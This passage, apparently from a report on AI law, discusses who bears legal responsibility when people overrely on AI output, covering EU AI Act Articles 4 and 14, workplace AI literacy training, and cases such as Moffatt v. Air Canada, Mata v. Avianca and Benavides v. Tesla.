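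A court may not know what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a hiring tool whose provider promises that each group's selection rate will be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. If the tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, it fails the provider's test because the ratio is 75%. But discrimination law may use a different standard, and the overseer has to protect the applicants' legal rights rather than enforce the provider's target.

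Article 14 also mentions only overreliance, not the opposite error of rejecting correct output. Providers could make their systems look compliant by encouraging overseers to reject more output, including correct output. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have accepted this drawback to keep people in charge. But others would bear some of the harm, such as a patient whose doctor dismisses a correct AI reading.

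### Training without a legal duty

Other governments have mostly promoted AI training without requiring employers to provide it. *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (Velasco, Pal and Schneider, 2026) compares several approaches. A United States executive order promotes AI literacy through schools, teacher training and apprenticeships, but doesn't require employers to take part. In its voluntary risk framework, NIST, the US standards agency, asks only that staff receive risk training relevant to their duties.

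Britain plans to work with companies such as Google and Microsoft to train 10 million workers by 2030. It gives people who finish certain short courses a government-backed digital badge. China has concentrated on schools, and Beijing alone enrolled about 1.8 million pupils in compulsory AI courses.

Courts in a country without an AI literacy law can still hold people responsible for trusting an AI, using much older rules on negligence, professional conduct and defective products.

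### The airline that answered for its chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could buy a ticket first and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. Its answer linked to the actual policy, which didn't allow applications after travel, and Air Canada refused the refund.

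In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation through its chatbot. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages, or about C$812 with interest and fees. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held Air Canada responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot.

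Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the right policy by following the link. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the airline's website against another. The airline said it would comply with the decision, which doesn't bind other courts.

Moffatt overrelied on the chatbot, but the tribunal considered this reasonable. A person can overrely without being negligent, so high rates of overreliance in an experiment don't show that users are to blame.

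### The lawyers who answered for their chatbots

American courts have treated lawyers very differently. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two lawyers in a suit against an airline submitted a brief citing six cases that ChatGPT had made up. One of the lawyers said he hadn't known it could invent cases. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly because they had kept defending the cases after the court questioned them. He did not object to lawyers using reliable AI tools, but held that they must make sure their filings are accurate.

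That excuse was soon less convincing, because the case became famous and courts and bar associations issued warnings. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart* (2025), a judge in Wyoming fined three lawyers over a filing in which eight of the nine cited cases didn't exist. Only one of them had used the AI tool, but the other two had let their signatures go on the filing without checking it.

In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a lawyer at the firm Butler Snow added false citations from ChatGPT to two court filings. He admitted that he knew the firm's AI policy and hadn't followed it. The Alabama judge publicly reprimanded him and two colleagues, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. She thought a fine wouldn't be enough, since so many lawyers had kept making the same mistake after earlier fines.

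The judge didn't punish Butler Snow itself, in part because the firm had warned its lawyers about AI and acted quickly once the problem came to light. She found these efforts reasonable, even though the firm's precautions hadn't prevented the false citations.

These cases suggest that lack of knowledge wasn't the main obstacle by 2025. The lawyer in *Mata* might have benefited from a short lesson on hallucinations, but the one at Butler Snow already knew what it would have taught him. The cases can't show how many other lawyers checked their citations because of a warning, since those lawyers don't appear in them.

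### The carmaker and the driver

*Benavides v. Tesla* (2025) concerned a 2019 crash in Florida. George McGee was driving a Tesla with Autopilot, a system that steers and controls the car's speed but requires the driver to stay alert. He dropped his phone and reached for it. The car went through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

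Tesla blamed McGee alone. He had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control, and he wasn't looking at the road. The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and led them to expect too much of it. McGee testified that he had expected the car to brake if something was in front of it.

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It set compensatory damages at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million. It also imposed $200 million in punitive damages on Tesla, bringing the company's total to about $243 million. Tesla said it would appeal.

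McGee's mistake resembles an omission error, since he relied on the car to detect what he wasn't watching for. Tesla had told drivers to pay attention, but the jury evidently didn't think this freed the company from all responsibility. A company that warns users about a failure can still share the blame if its design or advertising encourages them to ignore the warning.

### Does the nearest person get too much of the blame?

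The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that people often blame the human closest to a failure, even when that person had little control over the automated system. She compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. She says that by taking the blame, the human operator protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

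One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots stalled the plane. Much of the coverage blamed the pilots. Elish points out that automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions, and then returned control to them at a very difficult moment.

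In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Arizona while the car's safety driver was looking at a phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board named the driver's distraction as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about their complacency. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

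Elish's argument depends on the operator having little control, but this driver could have braked. Still, Uber had designed a job in which one person had to watch a car that usually drove itself, which people are bad at. The driver was responsible for looking at a phone, but Uber also bore responsibility because it relied so heavily on her attention.

Training can make this problem worse. If a hospital gives its doctors a course on AI errors and then expects them to approve 60 scans an hour, the course does little for patients, but it gives the hospital a record that the doctors knew the risk. When a doctor misses an error, the hospital can blame the doctor for ignoring the training, even though the workload may have made careful checking impossible.

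### The case for holding users responsible

Elish's argument is weak where the user had control. Anyone can look up a case in a legal database in a few minutes, and nobody forced the lawyers in Alabama or Wyoming to file citations they hadn't read. They were also paid for their judgement. Under Rule 11 of the US federal civil procedure rules, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a proper basis. Clients and judges depend on that certification, and they could rely on it far less if lawyers could blame their software.

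The American Bar Association's *Formal Opinion 512* (2024) advises lawyers that how much checking of an AI's output their professional duties require depends on the tool and the task. This is better guidance than telling people to verify everything.

Users who choose to rely on an AI also differ from people who bear the consequences without a choice. A consultant who pastes an unchecked figure into a report saves time. If the client always bore the loss from a mistake, the consultant would have less reason to check the next figure.

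Evidence is mixed on whether holding people responsible makes them check a system's output. In an experiment by Mosier, Skitka and Heers, holding professional pilots accountable had no significant effect on their errors. But in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer errors when they were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. Fines haven't stopped lawyers from citing invented cases in their filings, though there might have been more such filings without the fines.

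A legal test from a 1947 case about a runaway barge helps to explain why the courts treated Moffatt and the lawyers so differently. The American judge Learned Hand suggested that someone is negligent if they fail to take a precaution that is less of a burden than the harm it could be expected to prevent. Herley used nearly the same inequality to defend people who ignore security advice, but because Hand used it to decide who was at fault, a court can apply it to each party in turn. Suppose 1,000 customers ask an airline's chatbot the same question, and each would need ten minutes to find and read the real policy. Together they would spend about 167 hours checking. The airline already knows the policy and might correct the chatbot in a day, so it makes sense to hold the airline liable.

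A lawyer can check for an invented citation more easily than anyone else, unless the firm has software that does it automatically. A hospital sets its doctors' workload, so it is in the best position to prevent errors that they miss because of that workload. Where both sides could reasonably have prevented the harm, as the jury apparently thought in the Tesla case, dividing the fault gives each of them a reason to be more careful.

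### Does the law require evidence that training works?

EU officials have not asked employers to prove that their staff learned anything. The Commission said in its answers on the original, stricter Article 4 that employers didn't have to measure their staff's knowledge of AI or get a certificate, and could keep an internal record of training instead. The Bundesnetzagentur recommends, but does not require, regular evaluation of training.

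Velasco and colleagues found no published evidence that any AI literacy programme achieves what Article 4 calls for. They blame this partly on companies' motives, because most corporate courses teach people how to use AI productively rather than how it fails. They also point out that researchers developed existing AI literacy tests mainly for students and the general public. They advise against certificates until a validated test exists, since a certificate would make untested courses look rigorous.

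They propose a documented assessment of competence for people who oversee high-risk systems, at least once a year or whenever the system changes. This would be clearly better than an attendance record. But phishing training improved knowledge much more than behaviour, and the Butler Snow lawyer could presumably have passed a quiz on hallucinations.

The current rules give employers good reason to record their training but little reason to test whether it works. A record may help show that an employer took reasonable care, as Butler Snow's precautions did. A test might reveal that trained staff still miss most errors, and an injured person's lawyer could use that result against the employer.

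Article 14 comes closest to requiring evidence that awareness measures work, because it requires that people can oversee a high-risk system "effectively". Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this word sets the legal standard, and that the requirement becomes meaningless if nobody assesses whether the measures work. No court can settle the point under Article 14 until the article applies.

Technical standards may settle the question sooner. The AI Act presumes that a high-risk system complies if it meets the official European standards, so providers will probably follow them closely. According to the European Parliament's implementation timeline, *AI Act* (2025, since updated), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one such standard, on quality management, by October 2026. Laux and Ruschemeier want the standards to refer to the latest research on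 automation bias. The remaining standards could go further and require providers to test whether overseers catch planted errors, instead of only checking that someone has warned them.
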